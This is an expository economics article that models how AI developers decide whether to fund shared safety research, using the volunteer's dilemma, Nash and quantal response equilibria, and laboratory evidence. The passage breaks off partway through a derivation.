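# Who pays for shared AI safety research: the volunteer's dilemma with noisy best responses

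## Shared safety research as a volunteer's dilemma

The volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one player's payment is enough to benefit the whole group, but each player would rather someone else paid. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced it as a model of social traps in which everyone leaves a task to others and everyone loses. Companies that develop frontier AI models face roughly this choice when they decide whether to pay for shared safety research, meaning methods, tests or findings that every developer can use once one of them has paid.

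Game theory has two main accounts of what they might do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, players tend towards the better choice but sometimes take the worse one. The two accounts' predictions can differ on whether a larger group is more or less likely to contain somebody who pays.

Suppose five developers worry that their next models might behave well under evaluation and badly in use. A test that caught this would cost $20 million to build and would spare each developer an expected loss of $100 million. (These figures are invented.) Any one developer would gain by building the test if the other four weren't going to. But once one developer has built and published it, the others can use it for free. So each has a reason to wait, and if all five wait, the test doesn't get built.

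### Public goods and how contributions combine

Economists call something a public good when people can use it without using it up and non-payers can't easily be kept out. A stable climate is a standard example. A club good, such as a satellite network, isn't used up either, but its owner can keep others out. The test in the example starts out closer to a club good, since its builder could keep it in-house, and becomes a public good when it is published. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make a similar point about safety knowledge in general in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Intellectual property rules can hold a technique back for a time, they argue, but it eventually influences practice across a field used to open preprints and open-source code. The staff, money and computing power that produce the knowledge are scarce, so a developer has to take them from other uses.

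Economists expect developers to do too little shared safety research because the developer that does it bears the whole cost and captures only its own share of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the costs are fixed and upfront, and concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply for both reasons. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also treats safety research as a public good that poses a coordination problem for developers. It proposes that a government top up what developers give to a project, with a larger top-up the more developers contribute. Both arguments come from the general theory of research spending, and they do not establish how large the shortfall is or which developer, if any, will pay.

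Those questions depend on how individual contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that theorists had usually added contributions together, and described two other rules, under which the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, or as much as its largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. If safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers will come over the wall at its lowest point, only the weakest effort counts. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest wall matters.

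Some safety work adds up across contributors, such as hours that people spend looking for ways to make a model misbehave. The benefit from published methods depends mostly on the best one. Once one developer has released a good test for a dangerous behaviour, a worse one adds nothing and an equally good one adds little. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) puts the technical problems of making advanced AI safe in this best-contribution class, next to asteroid defence, although the players in that essay are governments. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) might belong in the same class.

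The low point in the wall is a better comparison for getting every developer to use the method. If four developers run the test and the fifth releases a model untested, that model can still do the damage. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes how a laboratory that adopts stricter research norms alone takes on the disclosure, documentation and adversarial checking, but gets no reciprocal benefit if its competitors carry on as before. The comparison is loose, because a developer that runs a test may also protect its own customers and reputation whatever its rivals do. It fits best where one careless developer could harm everybody.

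When the weakest effort decides the outcome, no player can rely on others' work to replace its own. Varian shows that identical players can then reach the best outcome for the group in a Nash equilibrium, although there are also equilibria with less effort, down to none. The difficulty is mostly assurance, since each player will do its part if it trusts the others to do theirs. When the best effort decides, one player's work makes everyone else's unnecessary, which encourages free riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play under all three rules, moving in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is least under the weakest-effort rule and greatest under the best-effort rule.

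Grace was more hopeful about goods of the best-effort kind. Following the economist Scott Barrett, Grace argued that at least one country will often find it worthwhile to supply such a good alone. Grace therefore expected a substantial attempt at the technical problems if countries were not racing each other. The two views are compatible. If one player stands to gain far more than the rest, or is the only one able to do the work, it will supply the good, and the others know that it will. If several players are about equally placed, as in Diekmann's game, each can hope that another will supply it.

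### The game and its equilibria

Each of n players decides whether to pay without seeing what the others decide. If at least one pays, every player gains a benefit B. Each player who pays bears the full cost c, even if others also pay, and c is smaller than B. A player who pays always gets B − c, while a player who does not gets B if someone else pays and 0 if nobody does. The choice depends on the cost ratio r = c/B, which is 0.2 in the example of the five developers.

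As Diekmann emphasised, no choice is best in all circumstances. A player does better to wait if somebody else will pay, and to pay if nobody else will. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, refusing to cooperate is better whatever the others do. With two players, the volunteer's dilemma becomes the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve.

In one kind of Nash equilibrium, exactly one player pays. That player's payoff would fall from B − c to 0 if they stopped, and any other player's would fall from B to B − c if they started, so nobody has a reason to change. No other combination of definite choices is stable, because if nobody pays, any player gains by paying, and if two or more pay, any of them saves c by stopping. Any of the n players could be the one who pays, so there are n equilibria of this kind. Each gives the group a total payoff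 of nB − c ($480 million in the example), which is the highest possible. But each player prefers the equilibria in which somebody else pays, and the rules of the game provide no way to choose among them.

The other kind treats the players alike: each pays with the same probability p. A player will leave the matter to chance only if paying and waiting are worth the same on average. Paying yields B − c. Waiting yields B whenever at least one of the other n − 1 players pays, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). Setting the two equal gives

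B − c = B[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

and so (1 − p)^(n−1) = r, or

p = 1 − r^(1/(n−1)).

The no-volunteer probability, the chance that none of the n players pays, is (1 − p)^n. Substituting for p gives r^(n/(n−1)). The exponent is 2 with two players and falls towards 1 as n grows. Because r is less than 1, the no-volunteer probability rises from r² towards r.

Adding potential payers makes failure more likely because of the condition for indifference. However large the group is, a player is indifferent between paying and waiting only if they believe the probability that nobody else pays is exactly r. The group fails if this player doesn't pay either, so the probability of failure is r(1 − p). A larger group lowers p, which raises this probability.

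The table gives the figures for a cost ratio of 0.2. The last two columns use the rate that would maximise the players' total payoff, which is derived below.

| Players (n) | Nash: chance that each pays | Nash: chance that nobody pays | Best common rate: chance that each pays | Best common rate: chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 55% | 8.9% | 74% | 1.7% |
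| 5 | 33% | 13.4% | 55% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 16% | 16.7% | 35% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 0.2% |

Adding players raises the chance of failure most when the group is small. Going from two players to five more than triples that chance, while going from ten to a hundred adds three percentage points. So in this model, when an industry has a handful of leading developers, their exact number matters a good deal.

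Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, connect the result to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups fall further short of the ideal supply of a collective good. Diekmann's version is striking because one payment serves any number of people, which favours large groups. It predicts that each individual becomes less likely to pay as the group grows and, separately, that it becomes more likely that nobody pays.

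The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found evidence for something like the individual effect in 1968, when they staged a seizure and watched whether a subject would report it. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that each group had only one real subject among assistants, so the experiment could not show how often a real group would have failed to report the seizure. According to the summary in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), later studies of the game itself support the prediction about individuals but mostly not the one about groups. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) even found that larger groups failed less often, which they could explain by modeling the players' responses as noisy.

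The mixed equilibrium is a poor outcome for the players. Each is indifferent between paying and waiting, so each expects B − c, which a player could guarantee by paying. In the example, the five developers together expect $400 million, $80 million less than with a single payer. Part of the loss arises because nobody builds the test 13.4% of the time. The rest comes from duplicate payments, since two or more developers pay for the same test 53.5% of the time. Exactly one developer pays in the remaining 33.1% of cases.

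Kopányi-Peuker notes that there are also equilibria between these two kinds, in which some players never pay and the rest choose at random. If three of the five developers were certain never to pay, the other two would be playing the two-player game, and the chance of failure would drop from 13.4% to 4%. The group does better with fewer plausible payers because those who remain have less reason to wait.

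Nash equilibrium allows both an efficient outcome, in which one player pays, and a wasteful mixed equilibrium, in which each player pays only with some probability, so it does not by itself predict that shared research will go unfunded. The usual argument for the mixed equilibrium is that identical players with no means of agreeing cannot settle on different roles. Diekmann concluded that the rational strategy can be determined only when players can communicate freely. Developers are few and can talk to one another, so an agreement on who pays is more plausible for them than for strangers in a laboratory. The mixed equilibrium probably best describes what happens if they talk and still cannot agree.

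### The efficiency benchmark

To call an outcome under-investment one needs a standard to compare it with. A single agreed payer is the best outcome of all, but it is a demanding standard for players who must choose separately and have nothing to tell them apart. A fairer one asks which common probability p would give such players the largest total payoff. That total is

nB[1 − (1 − p)^n] − npc.

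Raising p slightly adds n²B(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected benefits and nc to the expected costs. The total is at its largest where the two are equal, which gives

(1 − p)^(n−1) = r/n.

The condition for the best common rate is the one for the mixed Nash equilibrium with r/n in place of r, because a player who considers only its own payoff compares the cost with B, while the group would compare it with nB. Since r/n is smaller than r, the best common rate is higher than the Nash rate for every group of two or more. Under-investment means paying at a rate below this best rate.

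In the example, each developer should pay with probability 55%, compared with 33% in the mixed equilibrium. The chance that nobody builds the test then drops to 1.8%, and the expected total rises from $400 million to $436 million. Duplicate payments become more common, but they are worth it because each one wastes $20 million, while the five developers together lose $500 million when nobody pays.

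Diekmann discussed this rate under the name "superrationality", the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's term for choosing as one would want everybody in the same position to choose. The rate is not an equilibrium. If the other four developers each pay with probability 55%, the chance that none of them pays is r/n, or 4%. A developer that waits can then expect $96 million, while one that pays gets $80 million. Each would therefore want to pay less often than the benchmark requires, and would have to be held to it by something outside the game, such as an agreement, a subsidy or a rule. An agreement that named one payer and split the bill would do better still, because each developer would contribute $4 million and keep $96 million.

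### Assumptions in applying the game to developers

The arithmetic is exact, but it applies to developers only under strong assumptions, one of which is that they all have the same benefit and cost. Real developers differ in size, in skill and in how much a serious accident would hurt them. The effect of group size also changes when players differ and know only their own preferences. Battaglini and Palfrey show that the chance of success may then rise or fall as the group grows, while the average player's welfare always rises.

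The game also has all players decide once, at the same time, whereas developers release new models repeatedly, see some of what their rivals publish, and can wait. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) lists a known timing variant in which players watch each other and hold out for someone else to act. Repetition can help, because players can punish a rival who does not do its share. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) proves that sufficiently patient players who split the cost can sustain every efficient outcome by threatening to end cooperation for good after any breach. The proof does not show that developers would settle on such an arrangement.

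A third assumption is that one payer is enough and that each payer bears the full cost. This is reasonable for a test of one specific behaviour, but much less so for a long research programme that no single company could finish. Such a programme would be closer to the threshold versions of the game, where the benefit appears only if several players pay. Sharing the work can also change the prediction. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls quickly as more players join. If that cost is low enough to begin with, a larger group may become more likely to produce the good, which is the opposite of Diekmann's result.

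The game's most questionable assumption is that a developer can pay without losing its lead. In the game, a developer that pays loses only c and gains as much from the test as if a rival had built it. If developers are racing, though, one that assigns staff to the test has fewer people building its next model. Safety spending can also affect the pace of the race. In the race model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories that must all spend more on safety race faster, which offsets part of the gain. Some research would also help rivals directly. Blomquist and colleagues regard shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content as separate from capabilities, but reliability improvements as closely tied to them. A developer that published reliability improvements would make its competitors' products better as well as safer.

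The game also assumes that players care only about B and c. Bergstrom and colleagues doubt that a model with such players could explain Linux or Wikipedia, which thousands of unpaid contributors built. In their experiment, between 15% and 36% of subjects preferred to be the one who helped even if someone else would have done so, depending on the cost and on whether donors received public recognition. This result may not apply to companies, but a developer that wanted a reputation for safety might have a similar preference, and its effective cost would then be lower than the cost in its accounts.

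Nobody appears to have estimated the volunteer's dilemma, in its Nash or noisy form, on AI developers, so every application to them, including the five-developer example, is an illustration. In related work, *Coopshift* (2026) had language models play the game in groups of three, at cost ratios from 0.125 to 0.875. Its results are evidence about how the models behave, not about how the companies that make them behave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that a company supplying a language model to other businesses may spend too little on the model's safety because those businesses do not fully compensate it for the value created. The good in that analysis is the safety of one supplier's product, which rival suppliers do not share. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models researchers who decide whether to follow ethical norms. Following them requires costly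 restraint, which no single volunteer can exercise on everyone's behalf.

An estimate for developers would need the cost of each piece of research, which a company could in principle disclose, and its benefit, which depends on accidents that did not happen. It would also need a record of the times when developers could have paid and none did, which rarely leave a public trace. Successes are also hard to interpret, because when one developer publishes a test and the others use it, the outcome fits equally well with an equilibrium in which everyone expected that developer to pay and with a mixed equilibrium in which only one developer happened to pay.

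## How noisy best responses change the prediction

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, a small change in what a developer expects of its rivals reverses its best choice. In the example of five developers and a $20 million test, a developer that expects each rival to pay with probability 33.1% is indifferent between paying and waiting. If it expects 32%, paying is worth $1.4 million more than waiting, so a perfect responder always pays. If it expects 34%, waiting is worth $1 million more, so it never pays. Real companies are unlikely to respond this sharply, because nobody can estimate to within a million dollars the cost of an accident that has not happened.

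*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) replaced the jump in the best response with a gradual change. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players still hold correct beliefs about how often the others pay, as in a Nash equilibrium. But they make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often when it lowers their expected payoff more.

### From payoffs to a payment rate

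The calculation starts with what a player gains by paying instead of waiting. If each of the other n − 1 players pays with probability p, the difference is

B(1 − p)^(n−1) − c.

The first term is the benefit multiplied by the chance that this player's payment decides whether the research is funded. In a mixed Nash equilibrium the whole expression equals zero.

The next step turns this difference into a probability. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Their subjects' choices followed the difference in intensity, but became erratic when the difference was small. The simplest rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed, makes the probability of each choice proportional to its payoff. It doesn't work with negative payoffs, though,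 and adding the same sum to both payoffs changes its predictions. The logit rule avoids both problems by using exponentials:

probability of paying = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × payoff difference)).

The precision λ sets how strongly choices depend on payoffs. At λ = 0, players pay half the time regardless of payoffs. Suppose that B = 1, c = 0.4 and λ = 5. A player who would gain 0.1 by paying does so 62% of the time, and one who would gain 0.5 does so 92% of the time. An indifferent player pays half the time at any λ.

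The last step makes beliefs and behaviour agree. The probability that comes out of the logit rule has to equal the p that went into the payoff difference. Rearranging the rule gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ[B(1 − p)^(n−1) − c].

No simple formula gives p, but trial and error finds it quickly. If five players expect one another to pay at the Nash rate of about 20%, each is indifferent between paying and not paying, so under the logit rule they pay 50% of the time. If they expect 50%, paying loses them 0.34 on average, and they pay only 16% of the time. If they expect 30.4%, paying loses them 0.165 on average, and they pay 30.4% of the time. The expected and actual rates match, so 30.4% is a fixed point.

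Players in this equilibrium therefore take one another's mistakes into account. Each waits more than half the time, partly because the others sometimes pay when they shouldn't.

### Why noise can push either way

As p rises from 0 to 1, the left side of the equation increases from minus infinity to plus infinity. The right side decreases throughout, because a payment is less likely to matter when the others pay more often. The two sides are therefore equal at only one value of p, so there is exactly one equilibrium in which all the players pay at the same rate. Goeree and Holt (2005) proved this in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* for a wide class of noise distributions, including the logit.

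The equilibrium rate of paying lies between the Nash rate and one half. Suppose the Nash rate is below one half. If players paid at the Nash rate, they would be indifferent and would respond by paying half the time, so the equilibrium must be higher. If they paid half the time, they would do better not to pay and would respond by paying less than half the time, so the equilibrium must be lower than one half. When the Nash rate is above one half, the directions reverse. As λ rises, the equilibrium moves steadily from one half to the Nash rate.

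So noise raises the rate of payment if the Nash rate is below one half and lowers it if the Nash rate is above. The Nash rate, 1 − r^(1/(n−1)), is below one half exactly when

r > 2^−(n−1).

The right-hand side is the chance that nobody else pays when each of the other n − 1 players decides by tossing a coin. If r is larger than that chance, waiting is the better reply to players who decide this way. These are the games in which noise leads to more payment than perfect responses would. The threshold is 50% for two players, 25% for three, 12.5% for four, 6.25% for five and about 0.2% for ten.

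In the five-developer example r is 20%, well above the threshold of 6.25%. With a precision of 5 per $100 million, each developer's chance of paying rises from 33% to 41%, and the chance that nobody builds the test falls from 13.4% to 7.4%. If only three developers faced the same test, r would be below their threshold of 25% and noise would make each of them less likely to pay. (These values of λ are as hypothetical as the dollar amounts.)

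The effect of group size is clearer when the research is more expensive. The table holds B = 1, c = 0.4 and λ = 5 fixed.

| Players (n) | Nash: chance that each pays | QRE: chance that each pays | Best common rate | Nash: chance that nobody pays | QRE: chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 56% | 80% | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 63% | 25.3% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 47% | 31.8% | 16.3% |
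| 10 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 36.1% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 11.9% | 5.4% | 39.6% | 0.0003% |

With three to ten players, noise reduces under-investment but doesn't end it. Five noisy players each pay 30% of the time, which is above the Nash rate but below the best common rate of 47%. Their expected total payoff rises from 3.0 to 3.6, compared with 3.9 at the best common rate and 4.6 if they agree on a single payer. At the 30% rate, a player who pays loses on average by doing so, but each mistaken payment can benefit four other players. Everyone ends up better off because each player gains more from the others' mistakes than it loses from its own.

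Noise has the opposite effect when research is cheap and there are few developers, making it less likely that anyone pays. With three players, B = 1 and c = 0.1, the cost ratio is 10%, below the threshold of 25%. At λ = 5, each player's chance of paying falls from 68% to 59%, and the chance that nobody pays rises from 3.2% to 7.0%. Perfect responders would rarely leave such research unfunded, so mistakes can do more harm than good. Noise puts at risk projects such as an inexpensive test that would obviously help two or three leading developers.

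### Group size, duplicates and the role of precision

In the table, adding players makes failure more likely under Nash play and less likely under QRE. The reason is a floor under the rate of payment. The worst that can happen to a player who pays is that somebody else would have paid anyway, and then the loss is only c. So the payoff difference never falls below −c, and the rate of payment never falls below

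1 / (1 + e^(λc)).

Unlike the Nash rate, the rate with noisy best responses has a floor, which is 11.9% in the example. When every member of a large group pays at least that often, somebody will almost certainly pay.

Noisy play leads to duplicate payments. Among a hundred noisy players, about twelve pay on average, and eleven of those payments are wasted. In this example, the QRE rate is higher than the best common rate once the group has about 35 players, so the group over-invests by that benchmark. It is still much better off than at the Nash rate. A hundred players have an expected total payoff of 95 under QRE, compared with 60 under Nash play and 97 at the best common rate.

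There are fewer than a hundred frontier developers, however, and the reversal is less certain for small groups. Goeree and Holt proved that with any amount of noise, the no-volunteer probability eventually goes to zero as the group grows. Their proof that it falls with every added player requires enough noise. Under the logit rule, their bound implies that λB below 4 is sufficient. With λ = 20 in the example with c = 0.4, the chance of failure rises from 17% with two players to about 27% with seven or eight before it starts to fall, and it is still 19% with a hundred. So in the small groups that matter most for AI, whether QRE reverses the Nash prediction that an additional developer makes funding less likely depends on how precise the developers' responses are.

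Precision also affects whether a group can rely on a known payer, as in the Nash equilibria where one player pays and the rest wait. With five players, c = 0.4 and λ = 20, a noisy version of this equilibrium exists. The expected payer almost always pays, each of the others pays about once in 3,000 occasions, and nobody pays less than once in 100,000. With λ = 5, no such equilibrium exists. The other four would pay by mistake so often that the expected payer would start to wait for them. This would give them more reason to pay, and all five would drift back to a common rate of 30%.

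When every developer pays at the common rate, noise cuts the chance of failure from 32% to 16%. But it also destroys an informal understanding that one developer will pay, which would have cut that chance to almost nothing. Developers with imprecise responses would need something firmer than a shared expectation, such as a contract or a joint fund, to keep one of them paying.

### What noise could mean inside a company

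The randomness in the model needs some interpretation, because a company does not decide at random whether to spend $20 million. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, distinguish several interpretations. A player may miscalculate the value of an option, perhaps because working it out takes effort. The player's payoff may also include things the model omits. Or the player may respond perfectly to private information, so that its choice looks random only to others.

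A developer could easily make a mistake, because it has to guess how likely a hidden fault is, how much damage it would do, whether a test would find it and what its rivals are planning. Two competent teams could look at the same evidence and make different choices, especially when the two options are close in value.

Internal disagreement would have a similar effect. The safety team may want to build and publish a test while the product team wants the same engineers for the next release. If the outcome depends on who attends the meeting or which project has just slipped, the company pays for the test with some probability, even though each person has a firm view. The logit rule fits this case only if the company tends to make the better choice when its stakes are large, and some companies surely don't. If one department always wins regardless of the payoffs, the disagreement adds bias to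 the company's choice rather than noise.

Developers' choices can look noisy even if they make no mistakes, because some of their costs and benefits are private. One developer may have suitable engineers free between projects, while another has a large customer who keeps asking for this test. Suppose that each developer's true gain from paying differs from the public estimate by an amount that only the developer knows. If these amounts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, then developers who respond perfectly to their private information produce the same equation for p as developers who respond noisily to public information. Analysts can't distinguish the two explanations from the rate of payment alone.

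This reading also gives a way to judge whether a value of λ is plausible. In the five-developer example, a precision of 5 per $100 million corresponds to private differences with a standard deviation of about $36 million, nearly twice the cost of the test. Developers with very different exposure to an accident could differ that much, but it is a lot of hidden variation to assume about a cost that several of them could estimate.

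The interpretations have different consequences for policy. If the noise is error, then better estimates of risk and better forecasts of what rivals will do raise λ. In the example with five players and c = 0.4, raising λ from 5 to 20 lowers the rate of payment from 30% to 24% and raises the chance of failure from 16% to 26%. Better information makes the group worse off because each player gets better at leaving payment to the others. If the noise consists of private costs, the developers that pay tend to be those with low costs. Duplicate payments then waste less than the arithmetic suggests, and if a developer disclosed its low cost, its rivals might wait for it to pay.

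All of these readings assume that one player's noise is independent of another's, an assumption that favours large groups. The chance that ten developers all wait is the product of their ten separate chances only if they misjudge independently. If all ten rely on the same published evaluation and it wrongly shows that a danger is small, they will all wait, and adding an eleventh developer that reads the same evaluation hardly helps. Such shared errors seem quite likely in an industry where companies hire from one another and read the same papers.

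The model also assumes that each player draws noise afresh from the same distribution, which leaves out lasting differences between players. If one developer always cares more about safety than the rest, its rivals will learn to expect it to pay. *Application*, a chapter that re-estimates the model on the volunteer's dilemma experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith, addresses the fact that individual subjects' rates of volunteering varied more than a single λ could explain. Its extended versions of the model give each subject a personal taste for volunteering or a personal dislike of duplicate payments. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2023) works out more generally what QRE allows when players have different types, and includes the volunteer's dilemma as one case.

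Economists and political scientists have used QRE mostly on laboratory data from individuals. Goeree and Holt mention one exception, in which the political scientist Curtis Signorino applied it to international conflict. States are at least as internally divided as companies, so the model is not, in principle, limited to individuals.

### How much the model can rule out

A model that allows mistakes might fit any behaviour, and Haile and colleagues proved that QRE does in its most general form. For any game with finitely many players and choices, and any behaviour in which every choice has some chance of being made, some distribution of noise makes that behaviour a QRE.

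*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple example of how noise can make a player usually choose the worse option. The player chooses between an option worth 1 and another worth 2. The noise adds nothing to the better option. It adds 2 to the worse option with probability 90% and subtracts 18 with probability 10%, so its average is zero. The worse option appears to be worth 3 nine times out of ten, and the player then picks it. By changing the 90%, an analyst could "explain" any frequency of bad choices.

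The trick depends on giving the two options different kinds of noise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote their paper in response to an early draft by Haile and colleagues, and proposed to exclude such cases with four conditions on how choices respond to payoffs:

- every option has some chance of being chosen;
- the chances change smoothly as payoffs change;
- raising an option's payoff, with the others fixed, makes it more likely;
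- an option with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

They call an equilibrium that meets these conditions a regular QRE. The logit rule meets all four.

In the volunteer's dilemma, the conditions give the main result without the logit formula. If players pay less than half the time, the last condition means that paying must be the worse option, which is true only when the others pay more often than the Nash rate. So the rate must lie between the Nash rate and one half, as before. With five players and a cost ratio of 0.4, a regular QRE allows only rates from 20% to 50%. If many such groups paid 10% or 70% of the time, the model would be wrong for them.

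That restriction is real but loose. Within the permitted range, an analyst who knows n, B and c can always find a λ that fits a single observed rate exactly. In this example, a rate of 25% implies a λ of about 13, and a rate of 40% implies 1.5. An exact fit to one rate is therefore no evidence for the model. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues concede a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, where QRE can accommodate any rate of cooperation below one half.

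Better tests require the same λ to account for several games at once, such as groups of two, five and ten players, so that a bad model can fail. Haile and colleagues recommend this approach and say that their theorem is a problem for the usual way of testing QRE, not for the idea itself. They add that comparing games requires assuming that the noise stays the same, or changes in some known way, when the payoffs change. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) later derived inequalities that choices must satisfy under QRE whatever the shape of the noise. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) studied a model that is stricter than regular QRE but less specific than the logit.

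The reply to the objection is good enough for laboratory work, where an experimenter can run the same game with different group sizes. It helps less with AI developers, because their number changes slowly and each research project is a different game. A λ fitted to one episode would only describe that episode.

### Stakes and units

The value of λ depends on the units of payoff. If B is $100 million, then λ = 5 per $100 million is the same as 0.05 per million dollars or 0.00000005 per dollar. To compare experiments from different years, McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 US cents, as the software notebook *Doing statistical game theory* explains.

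Laboratory estimates therefore do not transfer to companies in any obvious way. *Application* estimates λ at about 11 in an experiment where the largest payoff was 1. One way to carry the figure over is to treat it as 11 per dollar. A developer that stood to gain a million dollars by paying would then have no measurable chance of error, and QRE would be practically the same as Nash equilibrium. Another way is to keep λB at its laboratory value, which assumes that a developer with $100 million at stake is as error-prone, relative to the stakes, as a student playing for small change. There is little reason to adopt either method. Goeree and colleagues warn in the primer that there is no reason to expect a λ that works in one experiment to work in another with different subjects and payments.

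The evidence on stakes does not support a fixed λ per dollar. If λ were fixed, scaling up all the payoffs in a game would move behaviour towards the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this with two-player games in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) and found little support for it. Allowing players to differ from one another improved the fit much more. In the paper on regular QRE, Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices did not become less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. They explain this by saying that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars.

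One remedy is a version of Luce's rule in which the odds of paying depend on the ratio of the two payoffs, raised to a power. Multiplying every payoff by a million then has no effect on the prediction. But adding a constant to both payoffs changes the ratio, and it is unclear what the constant should be for a company. Suppose a developer expects $80 million from paying and $90 million from waiting. If the analyst also counts $10 billion of revenue that the company will earn either way, the ratio is almost exactly 1, and the rule predicts a probability of paying very close to one half. The logit rule uses the difference between the payoffs, so it does not depend on such constants, but it does depend on the scale of the payoffs, which is also an arbitrary choice.

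Another remedy is to explain λ instead of assuming it. In *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020), players choose their own precision, and greater precision has a higher cost. A developer facing a $100 million decision would presumably buy a good deal of analysis, which suggests a high λ. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2023) starts from the idea that people make errors because they lack experience. This suggests a low λ, since no company has had much practice at deciding whether to fund safety research for its competitors. It is hard to say which consideration is stronger.

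The direction of the effect does not depend on any of this. The rule that noise raises payment when r > 2^−(n−1) contains only the number of players and the cost ratio, neither of which has units. The limits on the size of the effect also depend only on these two numbers. In the five-developer example, each developer pays between 33% and 50% of the time in any regular QRE. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody builds the test is between 3.1% and 13.4%, whatever the value of λ. With three developers, the range is only 8.9% to 12.5%, and noise can only raise the chance that nobody builds the test. With ten, the range is 0.1% to 16.7%, so a prediction for a group of that size is hardly possible without some idea of how precisely its members respond.

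## Experiments with players who face the same cost

The best measurements of how precisely players respond to their payoffs come from laboratory experiments in which people, usually students, play the volunteer's dilemma for money. The experimenter sets the number of players, the benefit and the cost, so an analyst can calculate both predictions exactly and compare them with the subjects' choices.

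### Groups of two to twelve

In the volunteer's dilemma experiment Goeree and colleagues published in 2017, subjects played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Each member received $1.00 in a round if at least one of them paid and $0.20 if nobody did. Paying cost $0.20. The benefit B is therefore $0.80 and the cost ratio r is 0.25.

Subjects paid less often in larger groups, as the mixed Nash equilibrium predicts. But larger groups went without a payer less often, while the equilibrium predicts they would do so more often. The table gives the predictions for the five group sizes. The QRE columns use the precision that best fits the subjects' choices, about 11 per dollar.

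| Players (n) | Nash: chance that each pays | QRE: chance that each pays | Best common rate | Nash: chance that nobody pays | QRE: chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 88% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 47% | 18.9% | 10.9% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 36% | 21.0% | 8.9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 22.0% | 7.2% |

The Nash chance of failure more than triples as the group grows from two players to twelve. Under QRE, the chance of failure rises slightly from two players to three and then falls, and in groups of twelve it is about a third of the Nash figure. The initial rise is possible because λB is about 9 here, and the proof by Goeree and Holt guarantees a steady fall only when λB is below 4.

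A single λ has to fit all five group sizes, as Haile and colleagues recommended. Goeree and colleagues estimated it at 11.0. In *Application*, the economist James Bland re-estimated it from the raw data with Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it with the data. He started with a range of 0.7 to 35.5, with its middle at 5, and got 11.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. At that λ, a subject who would gain 10 cents by paying does so about 75% of the time.

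The evidence is weaker for the larger groups. Goeree and colleagues ran only one session with groups of nine and one with groups of twelve, so an unusual set of students could have shifted either result.

In groups of three, the two predictions coincide at a 50% rate of payment, whatever the value of λ, because the cost ratio is exactly at the threshold where noise neither raises nor lowers the rate. An industry with three leading developers and a cost ratio near 0.25 would be in the same position. How often the developers funded tests wouldn't show whether they were responding precisely or noisily, and in the model, better estimates of their payoffs wouldn't change how often they paid. The coincidence is useful to experimenters because any rate other than 50% in these groups is evidence against both theories.

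### Differences between individuals

The subjects differed from one another much more than they would if they all had the same λ. In the three-player groups, for example, a single λ would mean that about 96% of subjects paid between 6 and 14 times out of 20.

Goeree and colleagues therefore tried two versions of the model in which subjects have personal tastes. In one, a subject gets a private pleasure δ from paying, which economists call warm glow. The gain from paying instead of waiting becomes

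B(1 − p)^(n−1) − c + δ.

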